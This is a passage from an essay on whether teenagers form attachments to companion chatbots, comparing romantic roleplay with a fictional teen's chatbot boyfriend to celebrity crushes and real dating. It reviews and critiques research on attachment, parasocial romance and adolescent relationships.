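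Mara's bond with Theo could therefore matter without replacing her bond with her parents. He might take over just one of their roles, such as comforting her late at night. It would also be unfair to hold him to a standard that a human boyfriend would fail after two months.

People also differ in what they expect from attachment figures. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) explains that researchers commonly measure these differences on two scales, anxiety and avoidance. Anxious people worry that others will leave them or don't care enough about them. Avoidant people are uncomfortable relying on anyone. People who score low on both scales have a secure style. When upset, an anxious teenager may message a friend and send four more messages if the friend doesn't reply within an hour, while an avoidant one may not tell the friend that anything is wrong.

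A chatbot could plausibly appeal to anxious teenagers because it never keeps them waiting, and to avoidant ones because it requires little from them. Securely attached people may respond to it too. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, suggest that people with a secure style are more likely to see a companion robot as responsive.

### Closeness, comfort and separation

Researchers disagree about whether anyone is attached to a chatbot in this sense. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of AI companions show all four marks. Khan and Blagrove reviewed a sample of studies of people interacting with robots and other artificial agents, and judged that none had established an attachment. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. De Freitas accepts what users say about their feelings, while Khan and Blagrove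 want to see how people behave when the agent is available and when it is not. Most of the gaps they found are tests that nobody has run, rather than tests that people have failed.

Closeness is the best documented of the four marks. De Freitas describes interviews with 14 users of Replika who talked to it daily, for minutes or hours, and sometimes kept it open while they worked. In another study, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Like the other Replika surveys, these studies cover current users and do not separate teenagers from other users.

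Hours of use alone don't show attachment, because attachment is a bond with one particular figure. Khan and Blagrove note that infants don't reliably choose the adult who does most of their routine care. They propose having a user choose between her own agent and a nearly identical one, with or without a copy of the shared history. Someone attached to a particular agent should prefer the original even if the other has the same history. Some owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo made a similar choice when they paid a repair firm to keep their own robot working instead of buying a newer model.

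That test suits a robot dog better than Theo. He has no body, and an exact copy of his description and notes would arguably be Theo. A fairer comparison for Mara would be a new character who is just as charming but has no history with her. If she were equally happy to tell the new character about her failed test, she would be seeking comfort from chatbots in general.

The evidence on comfort is mostly self-reported. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12% of US teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support, but not necessarily from one particular character. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites Xie and Pentina's finding, from the 14 Replika interviews, that people who are distressed and have little human company can become attached to a chatbot if its replies seem supportive.

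Observing behavior would be more convincing. Khan and Blagrove describe a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children had a companion robot at home for seven days. The children touched the robot more during a staged separation. This is close to what a safe haven requires, but a text character can't be touched. The researchers also compared families with a robot to families without one, so a different robot, or perhaps a large stuffed animal, might have had the same effect.

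Users have also grieved when a company changed or withdrew a companion chatbot, and this grief resembles separation distress. Researchers have to distinguish it from annoyance at a product that has stopped working. Khan and Blagrove argue that researchers should not deliberately separate children from such agents. If researchers follow that advice, evidence about how minors react to separation will have to come from outages and company decisions.

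*Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) surveyed 344 Character.AI users in January 2025. One wrote that the character "kept me from hurting myself some nights." Another said that leaving the character would be heartbreaking, even though he wasn't real. These statements fit the safe haven and separation marks well. Of the respondents, 84.5% described a feeling of growing together with a character.

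That percentage is weak evidence about users in general. Bhat recruited on two Reddit forums, one of them for people trying to quit, and sorted the answers into themes without a second coder. Bhat attributes the feeling of mutual growth to "several users" in the text but counts 291 in the table. Bhat did not ask respondents' ages, so we don't know how many were teenagers. The survey does show that some people experience a character as a source of safety, but not how common this is.

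### Whether software can be a secure base

If Theo were a secure base for Mara, she might audition for the school play more readily because she could tell him about it afterwards. De Freitas considers the evidence for this mark the most tentative of the four. It includes a six-week study, in which college students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one, and Robb and Mann's survey, in which some teenagers practiced conversation with companions. Neither finding is really about a secure base. The students may simply have received good advice, and the teenagers were using the chatbot to practice rather than taking a risk because they had it to rely on.

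Studies disagree on whether people who use companion chatbots socialize more or less with other people. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 612 users in mainland China. Those who felt more attached to their companion also reported a clearer sense of who they were, which was associated with more social activity offline. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less interaction with people, whereas a secure base should lead to more.

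The year-long study is better evidence on this point because Liu and colleagues questioned people only once. Their result may simply reflect that sociable people with a firm sense of themselves get on well with companion chatbots. But only 439 of the 1,182 people in the year-long study answered the second survey, and people who were withdrawing socially for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more.

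Khan and Blagrove suggest a more direct test, adapted from research on dogs and their owners. A person works on a very hard or impossible puzzle in several sessions. Her own agent is absent in some sessions, present but silent in others, and present and encouraging in others. In the remaining sessions, an equivalent agent that she doesn't know is present but silent. If her own agent is a secure base, she should persist longer when it is present, even if it is silent, and the unfamiliar agent should make no difference. For Mara, this might mean leaving Theo's chat open on the desk while she works.

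Software can't act physically, but that doesn't by itself rule it out as a secure base. Theo can't pick up a toddler who has fallen, as a father can. This would be decisive only if attachment depended on physical protection. Bowlby shifted his emphasis from physical closeness towards a person's judgment that the attachment figure is available, and later researchers emphasized feeling secure. Khan and Blagrove also cite Granqvist and colleagues, who argue that believers' relationships with God meet the criteria for attachment although God is physically absent.

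The comparison with God helps less than it first appears to, because believers generally think that God can act in the world, while Mara knows that Theo can't. How much he can help her depends on what she is afraid of. At an audition, the main danger is humiliation, and knowing that Theo will reply kindly afterwards may be enough for her to go in. If she is stranded at a party because her driver is drunk, she needs someone who can come and get her, and relying on Theo would leave her unsafe.

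A chatbot could therefore be a secure base for emotional risks but not for physical ones. Even for emotional risks, it must respond well when a teenager is distressed, and De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression and thoughts of self-harm. Khan and Blagrove favor designing agents that direct distressed users to people who can protect them. In the party example, Theo could help most by telling the teenager to call their dad.

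### Stever's extension to media figures

Researchers had extended the idea of attachment to one-sided relationships before companion chatbots became popular. Gayle Stever, who spent ten years observing fans of the singer Josh Groban, applied it to media figures in *Evolutionary Theory and Reactions to Mass Media* (2016). *Theoretical framework*, a set of notes on a later paper by Stever, defines a parasocial attachment as a parasocial relationship that also provides comfort and a feeling of security. Regular exposure creates a psychological closeness that makes up for physical distance. Stever considers such attachments healthy for most people.

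On this account, a girl who only has a crush on a television doctor isn't attached to him. She might be if she puts on the same episodes after every bad day and feels safer once he appears. Shu and colleagues extend the idea to AI, which they treat as a special case because the user interacts with it directly. They still call the bond one-way because the user receives support without having to give any.

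Khan and Blagrove object to loosening the definition of attachment in this way. They discuss Mitchell and Jeon's review of 30 studies of attachment to robots, all of which relied on subjective measures. Some of the researchers borrowed a questionnaire about romantic love, and others borrowed a scale for rapport in customer service. More than half of the studies lasted less than a day. Mitchell and Jeon defend a broader definition because a strict one would exclude most of the ties people form with robots. Khan and Blagrove reply that weaker ties should have their own names.

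The stricter usage is better here. If "attachment" covers a favorite singer, a blanket and a chatbot boyfriend, Mara's parents can be told that she is attached to Theo and still not know whether she depends on him to feel safe. Under the stricter usage, someone can still be attached to a media figure, but somebody has to demonstrate it. *Characterising the Influence of Parasocial Experience on the Media Figures' Audiences* (2026), a review of the research, found only one study that explicitly addressed parasocial attachment.

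Some evidence also counts against the idea that favorite media figures serve as safe havens. *An Attachment Perspective on Favorite Media Figures* reports on 200 people recruited online who described their favorite television figure. The researchers expected anxiously attached people to choose warm and emotionally stable figures, who might make them feel safe. Instead, they preferred figures who seemed anxious and insecure. Perhaps they were looking for someone like themselves rather than a protector.

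### What attachment questionnaires measure

Questionnaires about attachment to chatbots may measure something more general than a bond with one character. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 American adults, with an average age of 35, who used Replika or Character.AI. They then had 110 of them talk to a plain chatbot, Study Bot, once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants rated Study Bot on the same seven-point scales they had used for their own companions.

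| How much higher people rated their own companion | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Expected distress if unable to use it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The gap in attachment was statistically significant only in the second week. Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship can form quickly, even with a chatbot not designed to be humanlike. But people do not become attached to a stranger after a single conversation, at least in Bowlby's sense. It is more likely that participants carried over their feelings about their own companions, an effect the researchers also report, and that the attachment scale partly measures warmth towards chatbots in general.

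The other two rows, intensity and expected distress, support this reading. People's own companions scored clearly higher on both in all four weeks, although the gap in intensity was narrowing by the end. These two scores best distinguish a bond with one figure from general warmth. The intensity questions asked, for example, whether the companion was irreplaceable, which is close to Ainsworth's requirement that the bond be with one particular figure.

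The study has other weaknesses. Only 84 people remained in the fourth week, and those who had engaged less were more likely to leave, which could make Study Bot look more appealing over time. Study Bot was also less neutral than the word "generic" suggests, because its instructions described it as an AI companion. Hwang and colleagues found that people who saw more agency in a chatbot, meaning a capacity to think, plan and act, also engaged with it more and reported more attachment, but they caution that these associations don't establish causation.

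### How a chatbot's wording affects closeness

A chatbot's style can make children feel closer to it, even when they only read someone else's conversation. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) ran a preregistered online experiment with 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. Preregistered means that they recorded their plan in advance. Everyone read two short transcripts, in random order, of a chatbot talking with a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. In both, the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to the group.

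In the relational version, the chatbot wrote warmly in the first person, with lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you." In the transparent version, it said that AI doesn't have feelings and described what many students experience. The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Average rating by the children | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
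| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

This is good evidence that the wording caused the difference in felt closeness, since every child rated both versions. It doesn't show which part of the wording mattered, because the transparent chatbot was more impersonal as well as more honest, and the student's lines differed too. Children might have felt closer to the transparent chatbot if it had said warmly that it had no feelings.

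Kim and colleagues say that the children found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference of 0.41 was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Yet they treat a smaller difference in trust, 0.31, as real because it was significant (p = 0.015). Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two things are equal. With this many children and the spread of ratings in the study, a simple paired comparison of the average helpfulness ratings, 4.29 and 3.88, would be significant. The published test also adjusted for characteristics such as age, and the result of such a model can depend heavily on how the researchers enter them. The averages suggest that children found the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful, so they may find a chatbot less helpful when its style is more transparent.

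Asked which chatbot they would rather talk to, 67% of children chose the relational one, 14% the transparent one and 19% both equally. These percentages exclude 27 children who wanted neither and four who weren't sure. Among parents, 53% preferred the relational chatbot for their child and 29% the transparent one.

Parents of the children who preferred the relational style reported poorer family relationships than other parents did. These children also reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style, and had poorer peer relationships than those who liked both equally. Their average scores were still within the typical range, at 46.6 for family relationships and 51.3 for anxiety on scales where 50 is average and most people score between 40 and 60. Kim and colleagues therefore overstate the differences when they describe these children as socially and emotionally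 vulnerable. Only about 35 children chose the transparent chatbot, and they were unusually calm, with an average anxiety score of 44.9. Liking warm replies was the norm among the children studied and is not in itself a warning sign.

None of these children chatted with either version, and the transcripts had nothing to do with romance. Feeling close to a chatbot after reading 175 words is also very different from relying on it for security. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closer to measuring such reliance, in an experiment where people, not specifically teenagers, talked to an AI for a month. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly. Relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, but the effect peaked at a moderate setting. Users'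 sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month with every version, and faster with those that sought a relationship.

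## How teenagers learn romance, from celebrity crushes to dating

Mara's story with Theo comes at an age when many of her classmates are starting to date. What she learns from it adds to or replaces what teenagers ordinarily learn from crushes, friends and first relationships. Psychologists have studied these ordinary experiences for much longer than chatbots. Their findings suggest what a chatbot romance would have to provide to be useful practice, and what a teenager might miss if it replaced dating.

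### Four stages of romance

The psychologist B. B. Brown (1999) divided romantic development into four stages, which Erickson and colleagues summarize. A girl in the initiation stage, which begins around seventh grade, has crushes and perhaps a first boyfriend, but she is mostly finding out who she is and how to talk to someone she likes. In the status stage, she pays close attention to her friends' views on whom she could go out with and how couples should behave. In the affection stage, the relationship matters more to her than what her friends think of it. The last stage, bonding, is a mature and committed partnership.

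Relationships between boys and girls usually begin in groups, according to Furman (2018), in *The Romantic Relationships of Youth*. Teenagers first go to parties and similar events in mixed groups, then go on group dates, and later go out as couples. They seldom pair off with one of their closest friends, perhaps because an unwelcome advance could end the friendship.

Many teenagers do not follow this order. Erickson and colleagues object that development is rarely so straightforward, and that not everyone wants or finds a lasting partnership. Furman and Winkles (2011) hesitate to say that most young people follow the same path. Furman notes that about half of adolescents who have had a relationship have also deliberately avoided one for at least a few months. A 16-year-old without a boyfriend is therefore not necessarily behind. The stages are more useful for describing what occupies teenagers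 than for judging whether a teenager is on schedule.

The best-known US figures on teenage relationships come from Carver, Joyner and Udry (2003), who used a large national survey from the 1990s that asked adolescents whether they had had a "special" romantic relationship in the past 18 months. Erickson and colleagues, Furman, and *Adolescent Romantic Relationships* (Collins, Welsh and Furman, 2009) cite these figures for different ages, and the table combines them.

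| Age | Had a special romantic relationship in the past 18 months |
|---|---|
| 12 | 25% |
| 13 | 36% |
| 14 | 44% |
| 15 | 53% |
| 16 | 55% |
| 17 | 70% |
| 18 | 72% |

These figures are probably too high for today's teenagers, because teenage dating has declined somewhat in recent years (Sevareid, Guzzo and colleagues, *Unique Aspects of Adolescent and Young Adult Romantic Relationship Attitudes*). Dating is still likely to be much more common than romantic roleplay with chatbots, which 8% of US teenagers reported in Robb and Mann's survey.

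Dating also depends heavily on where a teenager lives. *Romantic relationships and adolescent depression in China* (Zhu, Kong and Zhou, 2025) analyzed the answers of 6,718 junior high school students from a national survey in 2014–15. At an average age of almost 14, only 785 of them (12%) had ever had a romantic relationship. The US figure is 44%. The questions differed, but wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

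### What early relationships teach

Teenagers argue more with a boyfriend or girlfriend than with their friends. Collins and colleagues report that partners also respond to them less well than best friends or mothers do. Yet the teenagers felt that their partners supported them more than their mothers did. They may have assumed that their partners would treat them as they treated their partners. Suppose Mara is dating Daniel, a boy in her class. Because she would cancel anything to comfort him, she may assume that he would do the same for her. If he goes to basketball practice one evening when she needs comfort, she will be upset, but she will learn something about him that she could not have learned by imagining him.

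Some teenagers anxiously expect rejection, are quick to see it and overreact to it, which psychologists call rejection sensitivity. Collins and colleagues report that partners do reject these teenagers unusually often. The expectation may help cause the rejection, since a boy who accuses his girlfriend of losing interest whenever she answers late gives her a reason to leave him. Other teenagers hide their opinions for fear of losing a partner. This self-silencing is associated with poorer communication between partners and more symptoms of depression.

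Teenagers start learning how to behave in a relationship well before they date. Simon, Bouchey and Furman (1998) argue in *The Social Construction of Adolescents’ Representations of Romantic Relationships* that teenagers' expectations of romance draw on their parents, their friends, the couples they know and the surrounding culture, as well as on their own partners. Friendship is especially good preparation because neither friend is in charge, so they have to decide together what to do. Furman describes a study that followed people from infancy and found that those with a secure bond to a parent got along better with other children, which predicted better friendships in adolescence and, through these, better romantic relationships in early adulthood.

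This makes it hard to tell how much dating itself teaches. Furman reports that people who had fewer partners and better relationships in mid-adolescence tend to have better relationships as young adults. Collins and colleagues add that teenage relationships lasting several weeks to several months appear to prepare teenagers effectively for later ones. But a teenager who is good at friendship would probably have good relationships at both ages even if early dating had taught her nothing.

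The research does suggest five skills that a person needs in a relationship, wherever she learns them:

- **Bearing rejection:** accepting that someone doesn't want to go out with her, or no longer wants to, without deciding that nobody ever will and without punishing him for it.
- **Reading another's wishes:** working out what a partner wants when he hasn't said so and it differs from what she wants.
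- **Negotiating:** saying what she wants, listening to what he wants, and finding something they can both accept.
- **Repairing quarrels:** returning to a partner after a fight, admitting her share of the fault and changing what caused it.
- **Respecting refusal:** stopping when a partner says no or seems unwilling, even if she is disappointed.

Knowing about these skills is easier than using them. A teenager who can explain why one should respect a refusal may not do so when she badly wants a different answer. Furman describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of school programs against dating violence. The programs taught students about the violence and made them less accepting of it, but changes in actual violence were less apparent, and few of the studies had measured it.

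### The costs of dating, and teenagers who do without it

Dating can harm teenagers as well as help them. Furman reports that those in romantic relationships have more symptoms of depression, particularly girls and younger adolescents, while romantic involvement in early adulthood is associated with fewer symptoms. He explains the pattern at younger ages by noting that early daters were already less well adjusted than their peers and that a relationship is stressful for a 12-year-old. Collins and colleagues suggest that break-ups may be more harmful than relationships themselves, since a break-up is the most common trigger of a first episode of major depression. A partner can also be dangerous. In a US survey that Furman cites, 14% of adolescent women and 6% of adolescent men said that someone had sexually coerced them in the previous 12 months.

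However, a good partner can help. Furman describes a study that measured early adolescents' depression before and after they began a relationship. Those with many symptoms improved if they dated somebody less depressed.

In the Chinese survey, students who had dated averaged 2.43 on a five-point depression scale, compared with 2.13 for those who hadn't. Most of that gap remained after Zhu and colleagues accounted for family, school and other differences. The gap was smaller among students whose best friends had also dated, and the researchers conclude that having such friends reduces the effect of romance on depression.

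Their coefficients suggest a different reading. The researchers sorted students by whether none, one or two, or many of their five best friends had dated. With each step, the depression score rose by about 0.25 points among students who had never dated, but by only about 0.04 among those who had. The gap between the two groups therefore narrows because students who hadn't dated were unhappier when their friends had, perhaps because they felt left out. The researchers' interpretation of the finding about disapproval is easier to accept. Students who had dated scored about 0.2 points higher if they thought their peers objected to teenage romance, although there were only 44 such students. The survey can't establish whether dating or unhappiness came first, since unhappy students may also look for a boyfriend or girlfriend for comfort.

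Teenagers who don't date can do well. Douglas and Orpinas (2019) compared 594 tenth graders in the US state of Georgia, grouped by how often they dated between sixth and twelfth grade. HomeWord's *Social Misfit or Normal Development?* lists the four groups as low, increasing, high middle and frequent. According to the University of Georgia's *Teens who don’t date are less depressed and have better social skills*, teachers rated the students who rarely or never dated as more socially skilled, better leaders and less depressed than other students. Fewer of these students described themselves as sad or hopeless. They rated their relationships with friends, at home and at school about the same as other students did.

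Teachers see how students behave in class, and may rate a calm student's social skills highly without knowing how she would handle a jealous boyfriend. But the students' own answers about sadness agree with the teachers' ratings, and are strong evidence against the idea that a 16-year-old who doesn't date must be a misfit.

Never dating as a teenager may be different from starting late. *Patterns of Romantic Relationship Experiences and Psychosocial Adjustment* (Gonzalez Avilés, Finn and Neyer, 2020) followed 2,457 young Germans from an average age of 16 to 25. The 22% who had no relationship between the ages of 10 and 20 were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than those who had dated moderately, both in adolescence and in young adulthood. They were also lonelier than those who had started late. These findings don't contradict Douglas and Orpinas, because many tenth graders who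 haven't dated will do so by 20. Being single may not have made the Germans lonely, since lonely teenagers may have fewer chances to meet anyone.

Teenagers who don't date also differ in whether they want to. *First and Later Dating Experiences and Dating Violence among High School Students* reports that a third of those with no dating experience had someone in mind they would like to date, a third were afraid to ask, and 22% did not know how. These percentages would fit a group of only 27 students, so they are at best a rough guide. If Mara spends a year with Theo and doesn't date, she may have missed nothing she needed, especially if she still sees her friends. It would be more worrying if she wanted to ask Daniel out all year and used Theo to avoid it.

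### Crushes on celebrities and fictional characters

Crushes are more common than relationships in early adolescence. Furman reports that about half of early adolescents currently have a crush on someone of the other sex. Many teenagers also have parasocial romances with singers, actors or fictional characters. Karniol (2001) studied girls who idolized male stars and saw these crushes as a safe transition to dating. A girl can find out what being in love feels like before she risks a boy turning her down or talking about her at school. According to Erickson and colleagues, Karniol proposed that girls first admire female role models, then fall for rather feminine male stars, and later prefer more masculine ones.

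Karniol claims that a crush on a singer is safe and that it helps a girl move on to dating. Such a crush is certainly safer than most dates, but whether it leads to dating is less clear, and adults have these crushes too. *People with unfulfilled romantic needs form stronger attachments to fictional characters* (Petrova, 2026) describes two studies by Nicole Liebers of the University of Würzburg. In the first, 96 moviegoers in Germany answered questions as they left *Wonder Woman*, *Baywatch* or a *Transformers* film. Single people had felt more love for their favorite character than people in relationships had. In the second, 358 volunteers recalled a film character they were attracted to, and again single people reported stronger feelings. Among those with a partner, the less satisfied they were with the relationship, the more they loved the character. These crushes seem to have made up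 for something missing, which can happen in adults as well as teenagers.

Erickson and colleagues place crushes on media figures just before Brown's initiation stage and divide them into emotions, thoughts, behavior, and fantasies. Suppose Mara, at 12, had a crush on a singer named Kai. She was sad for him when his father died, and cheerful when she came home to his posters. She wondered whether he really loved his girlfriend, and what Mara had in common with him. She collected pictures of him and wrote to him on social media. In bed at night, she imagined that he picked her out of the crowd at a concert.

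The researchers warn against judging a crush by behavior alone, since a girl with little money or no concert hall nearby may be just as much in love as one who sees every show. They give fantasy a large role because a teenager may care more about the Kai she imagines than the real one. They also suggest that these crushes are particularly useful to gay and bisexual teenagers, who may have nobody nearby they can safely date. Their ideas are a proposal for research, and they call for a questionnaire covering all four parts and a study that follows people from early adolescence into adulthood.

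People seem to get some of the same pleasures from a crush on a media figure as from a relationship, but seem to learn less from it. For *Parasocial Romance*, Adam and Sizemore (2013) asked 86 college students to rate statements about their current or most recent partner and about a favorite media figure they found attractive. The table shows their average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Partner | Media figure |
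|---|---|---|
| Makes me happy | 4.27 | 2.84 |
| Makes me not feel alone | 4.17 | 2.55 |
| Helps me learn about relationships | 3.74 | 1.99 |
| Does what I want | 2.23 | 1.41 |

The costs were lower too, averaging 1.40 for the media figure and 2.80 for the partner. Since Adam and Sizemore asked only for an attractive favorite, some students were probably describing an actor they just liked to look at, which would lower the media figure's scores. But for both the media figure and the partner, students scored learning about relationships lower than company or happiness, and for the media figure it was close to the bottom of the scale. If Karniol is right that such crushes prepare people for dating, these students were largely unaware of it.

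### Whether a crush raises expectations of love

A crush might also teach the wrong lessons. Kai never forgets a birthday or sulks, because Mara never imagines it. Tukachinsky and Dorros (2018), in *Parasocial Romantic Relationships, Romantic Beliefs, and Relationship Outcomes in USA Adolescents*, compared such daydreams to children's pretend play, in which they try out roles and feelings. But they suspected that a romance without arguments or rejection would leave teenagers with an unrealistic picture of love.

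The survey covered 153 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, of whom 117 were recruited through a commercial panel and the rest through word of mouth, social media and flyers. Among the teenagers, 72.5% had had a crush on a media figure, and about half had had more than one. Those with several crushes answered questions about the most intense one, and those who had never had a crush answered about their favorite media figure. Respondents rated their emotional involvement with the figure, such as whether they felt the two were meant for each other, and separately rated their physical attraction. They also rated nine idealized statements about love, including one that they would be pleased by everything they learned about a long-term partner.

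Among teenagers alike in age, sex, dating experience and the other characteristics in the analysis, those who were more emotionally involved held more idealized beliefs (standardized β = 0.26). Each extra point of involvement on a seven-point scale went with an average of 0.13 more points on the belief scale, also out of seven, so the expected difference between the least and most involved teenagers is less than one point.

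Physical attraction showed no clear link with beliefs (β = 0.10). Tukachinsky and Dorros suggest that sexual attraction may affect ideas about sex more than ideas about love. The scale may also have had too little room to detect a difference, because the average attraction rating was already 6.08 out of 7.

Only 40 of these teenagers were in a relationship, so the researchers studied feelings about real partners in 274 college students, four-fifths of them women. The students first recalled their crushes from growing up. Two to three weeks later, they described their beliefs about love and, if they had a partner, how they felt about the relationship. Students who recalled more emotional involvement in their crushes again tended to hold more idealized beliefs about love (β = 0.30). Those with partners also tended to be less satisfied and to view their partner less favorably. Recalled physical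 attraction predicted neither satisfaction nor how they viewed their partner.

The study's most striking finding, about relationship satisfaction, rests on about 64 people. Each extra point of recalled involvement went with satisfaction 0.21 points lower on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.36). A student who rated her involvement in her old crush 6 rather than 2 would rate her current relationship about 0.8 points lower. Given the interval, that difference could be anywhere from 0.3 points, a slight disappointment, to 1.4 points, which would mean a rather unhappy couple. Most of the students were content, with an average satisfaction of 4.03.

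Idealized beliefs about romance explained little of the link between old crushes and present dissatisfaction. Tukachinsky and Dorros had suggested that a crush might raise a person's comparison level, the standard against which she judges a relationship, so that an ordinary boyfriend would fall short. But beliefs accounted for only about a fifth of the link with satisfaction, and two statistical tests disagreed on whether that part differed from zero. They accounted for almost none of the link with how people viewed their partners. The researchers conclude that something else must be at work. The questionnaire may also have missed the relevant standard, since a girl can doubt that love conquers all and still notice that her boyfriend is less attentive than Kai was in her daydreams.

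Erickson and Dal Cin (2018), in *Romantic Parasocial Attachments and the Development of Romantic Scripts, Schemas and Beliefs*, surveyed college women about their teenage crushes on media figures. Those who recalled more intense crushes were more likely to have experienced passionate love, but their self-esteem also depended more on their relationships, and they judged their sexual experiences more negatively. Erickson and colleagues report that 92% of the women recalled such a crush from early adolescence. Having one therefore predicts almost nothing about how a girl will turn out, and any warning sign would have to be in how intense the crush is.

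### Why these surveys cannot show cause

Both studies of college students relied on memory, and how people feel now can change what they remember. Suppose 100 women all had crushes at 13 that they would have rated 4 out of 7 for strength at the time. At 20, the 50 with disappointing boyfriends remember their crushes fondly and rate them 5, while the 50 with good boyfriends remember a silly phase and rate it 3. A survey would find that stronger crushes go with unhappier relationships, even though the crushes were equally strong and hadn't affected the relationships. Tukachinsky and Dorros's study separated its questionnaires by two or three weeks, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the students were already with their boyfriends or girlfriends when they recalled the crush.

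Romantic beliefs may also influence crushes. A teenager who already thinks that each person has one true love may fall harder for a singer and later expect more from a partner. Tukachinsky and Dorros acknowledge this, and add that some people may be inclined to fall in love more often and more intensely. This could explain why women with intense crushes in Erickson and Dal Cin's survey had also experienced more passionate love. Liebers's results also raise the possibility that dissatisfied people turn to fictional characters for what they lack. That could partly explain the satisfaction result if some of the students were still in love with the same media figure.

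Researchers could separate these explanations with a cross-lagged study. They would ask 12-year-olds about their crushes and their beliefs about love, repeat the questions every year, and test whether each predicts later change in the other. If crushes raise expectations, girls with stronger crushes at 12 should idealize love more at 13 than girls with weaker crushes who began with the same beliefs. The study could still miss a cause that changes over the same period, such as friends becoming obsessed with romance. But it would rule out faulty memory of the crush, which the existing surveys can't do.

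### How a poster differs from a partner who answers

Mara can idealize both Kai and Theo, and neither is physically present in her life. If emotional involvement with a singer raises expectations, involvement with Theo might too. But the two romances differ in ways that could make Theo's influence stronger, weaker or different.

| | Kai, on a poster | Theo, played by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes up the romance | Mara, in her head | Mara and the software, in writing |
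| What his words respond to | His own life and his audience | What Mara has just written |
| Whether he can make an advance | Only in her imagination | Yes, in the text |
| What happens if he disappoints her | She has to accept it or stop being a fan | She can often replace his reply |
| Who else knows him | Friends and thousands of other fans | Nobody, unless she tells them |
| When new material arrives | When he releases or posts something | Whenever she writes |
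| What a company gains | It sells music, tickets and posters | It keeps a user for its app |

Because Theo answers, Mara has to put her feelings into words and share them, which she never had to do with Kai. That makes talking to Theo closer to dating. He may also be harder to idealize than a man who never speaks to her, because he can be awkward or dull in ways she wouldn't have imagined. But she can delete the awkward line, and a daydream that replies may be more convincing than one she has to keep up alone.

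Kai gives Mara better practice with rejection than Theo does, because Kai has a life that doesn't depend on her. Tukachinsky and Dorros mention YouTube users who described themselves as 15-year-old girls and reacted with jealousy when the television doctor they loved kissed another character. They couldn't change the scene. A fan whose favorite singer gets married also has to live with a small rejection, even though the singer doesn't know he has rejected her. Theo has a girlfriend only if the story gives him one, and Mara can write her out again.

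A crush on a singer can also be a social activity. Girls trade pictures and argue about whether he is handsome. Erickson and colleagues point out that girls learn from these conversations what their friends consider normal in love. A friend can tell Mara that Kai's new song about following a girl home is creepy. If Theo writes something similar, nobody else is there to object, and Mara may take it for romance.

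Finally, a romance with Theo leaves a written record. Tukachinsky and Dorros point out that two girls can love the same rebellious star but imagine different stories. One imagines running wild with him and the other imagines reforming him with her love, so they are rehearsing different expectations of what a couple does. A survey that measures only the strength of the crush would miss this difference. Researchers would have to ask Mara what she daydreamed about Kai, but they could read her chats with Theo if she and her parents agreed.

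## Roleplay as practice for real relationships

Some people see conversations like Mara's with Theo as good practice for dating. Their reasoning, the rehearsal argument, has four premises:

1. Romance requires skills that people have to learn.
2. Romantic roleplay exercises some of these skills.
3. People who exercise a skill in roleplay also get better at it with other people.
4. Because roleplay is safe, teenagers try things in it that they would otherwise not try at all.

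If all four premises are true, roleplay should prepare teenagers for relationships, and shy teenagers most of all. Few people would dispute that romance takes skill. The other premises are harder to judge, partly because they are in tension with each other. Mara dares to ask Theo out because she has nothing to lose if he says no, but for the same reason she would learn little about coping with rejection if he did.

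"Practice" covers several activities. A teenager may rehearse what to say, such as how to invite someone to a party. She may explore her own wishes or identity, such as what kind of partner she likes or which name suits her. Or she may learn to respond to what another person wants. A chatbot can help her rehearse and explore even if it wants nothing itself, but learning to respond to someone's wishes seems to require someone who has them.

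### Which skills roleplay exercises

Romantic roleplay with a chatbot can involve all five skills that teenagers need in a first relationship, but it exercises each only partly.

| Skill | What Mara can practice with Theo | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing rejection | Writing a dignified answer to a no | She can replace the no, and nobody at school hears of it |
| Reading another's wishes | Noticing hints in what he writes | He has no wishes apart from the story |
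| Negotiating | Saying what she wants | He may give in as soon as she says it |
| Repairing quarrels | Wording an apology | She can delete the quarrel |
| Respecting refusal | Stopping when he says no | She can have the software write a yes |

Of these skills, roleplay gives Mara the least practice in reading wishes, because she can hardly be wrong about Theo. If she notices that he is quiet and writes that he must miss his old school, he will probably turn out to miss it, because the model continues the text it receives. The same guess about Daniel, the boy in her class, might be wrong. He might be quiet because she laughed at his shoes, and she would have to ask him to find out.

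Negotiation practice suffers if the chatbot is too agreeable. *Rehearsal* (2023) describes a system for teaching people to resolve conflicts, built on the language model GPT-4. When the developers only told the model to play someone in a dispute, it started proposing solutions early, even if the user had offered none. They then added steps in which the model classified each of the user's messages, for example as a threat or an appeal to shared interests, and estimated how much the message would help settle the dispute. With these steps, the model gave way to messages that were likely to help and resisted those that weren't.

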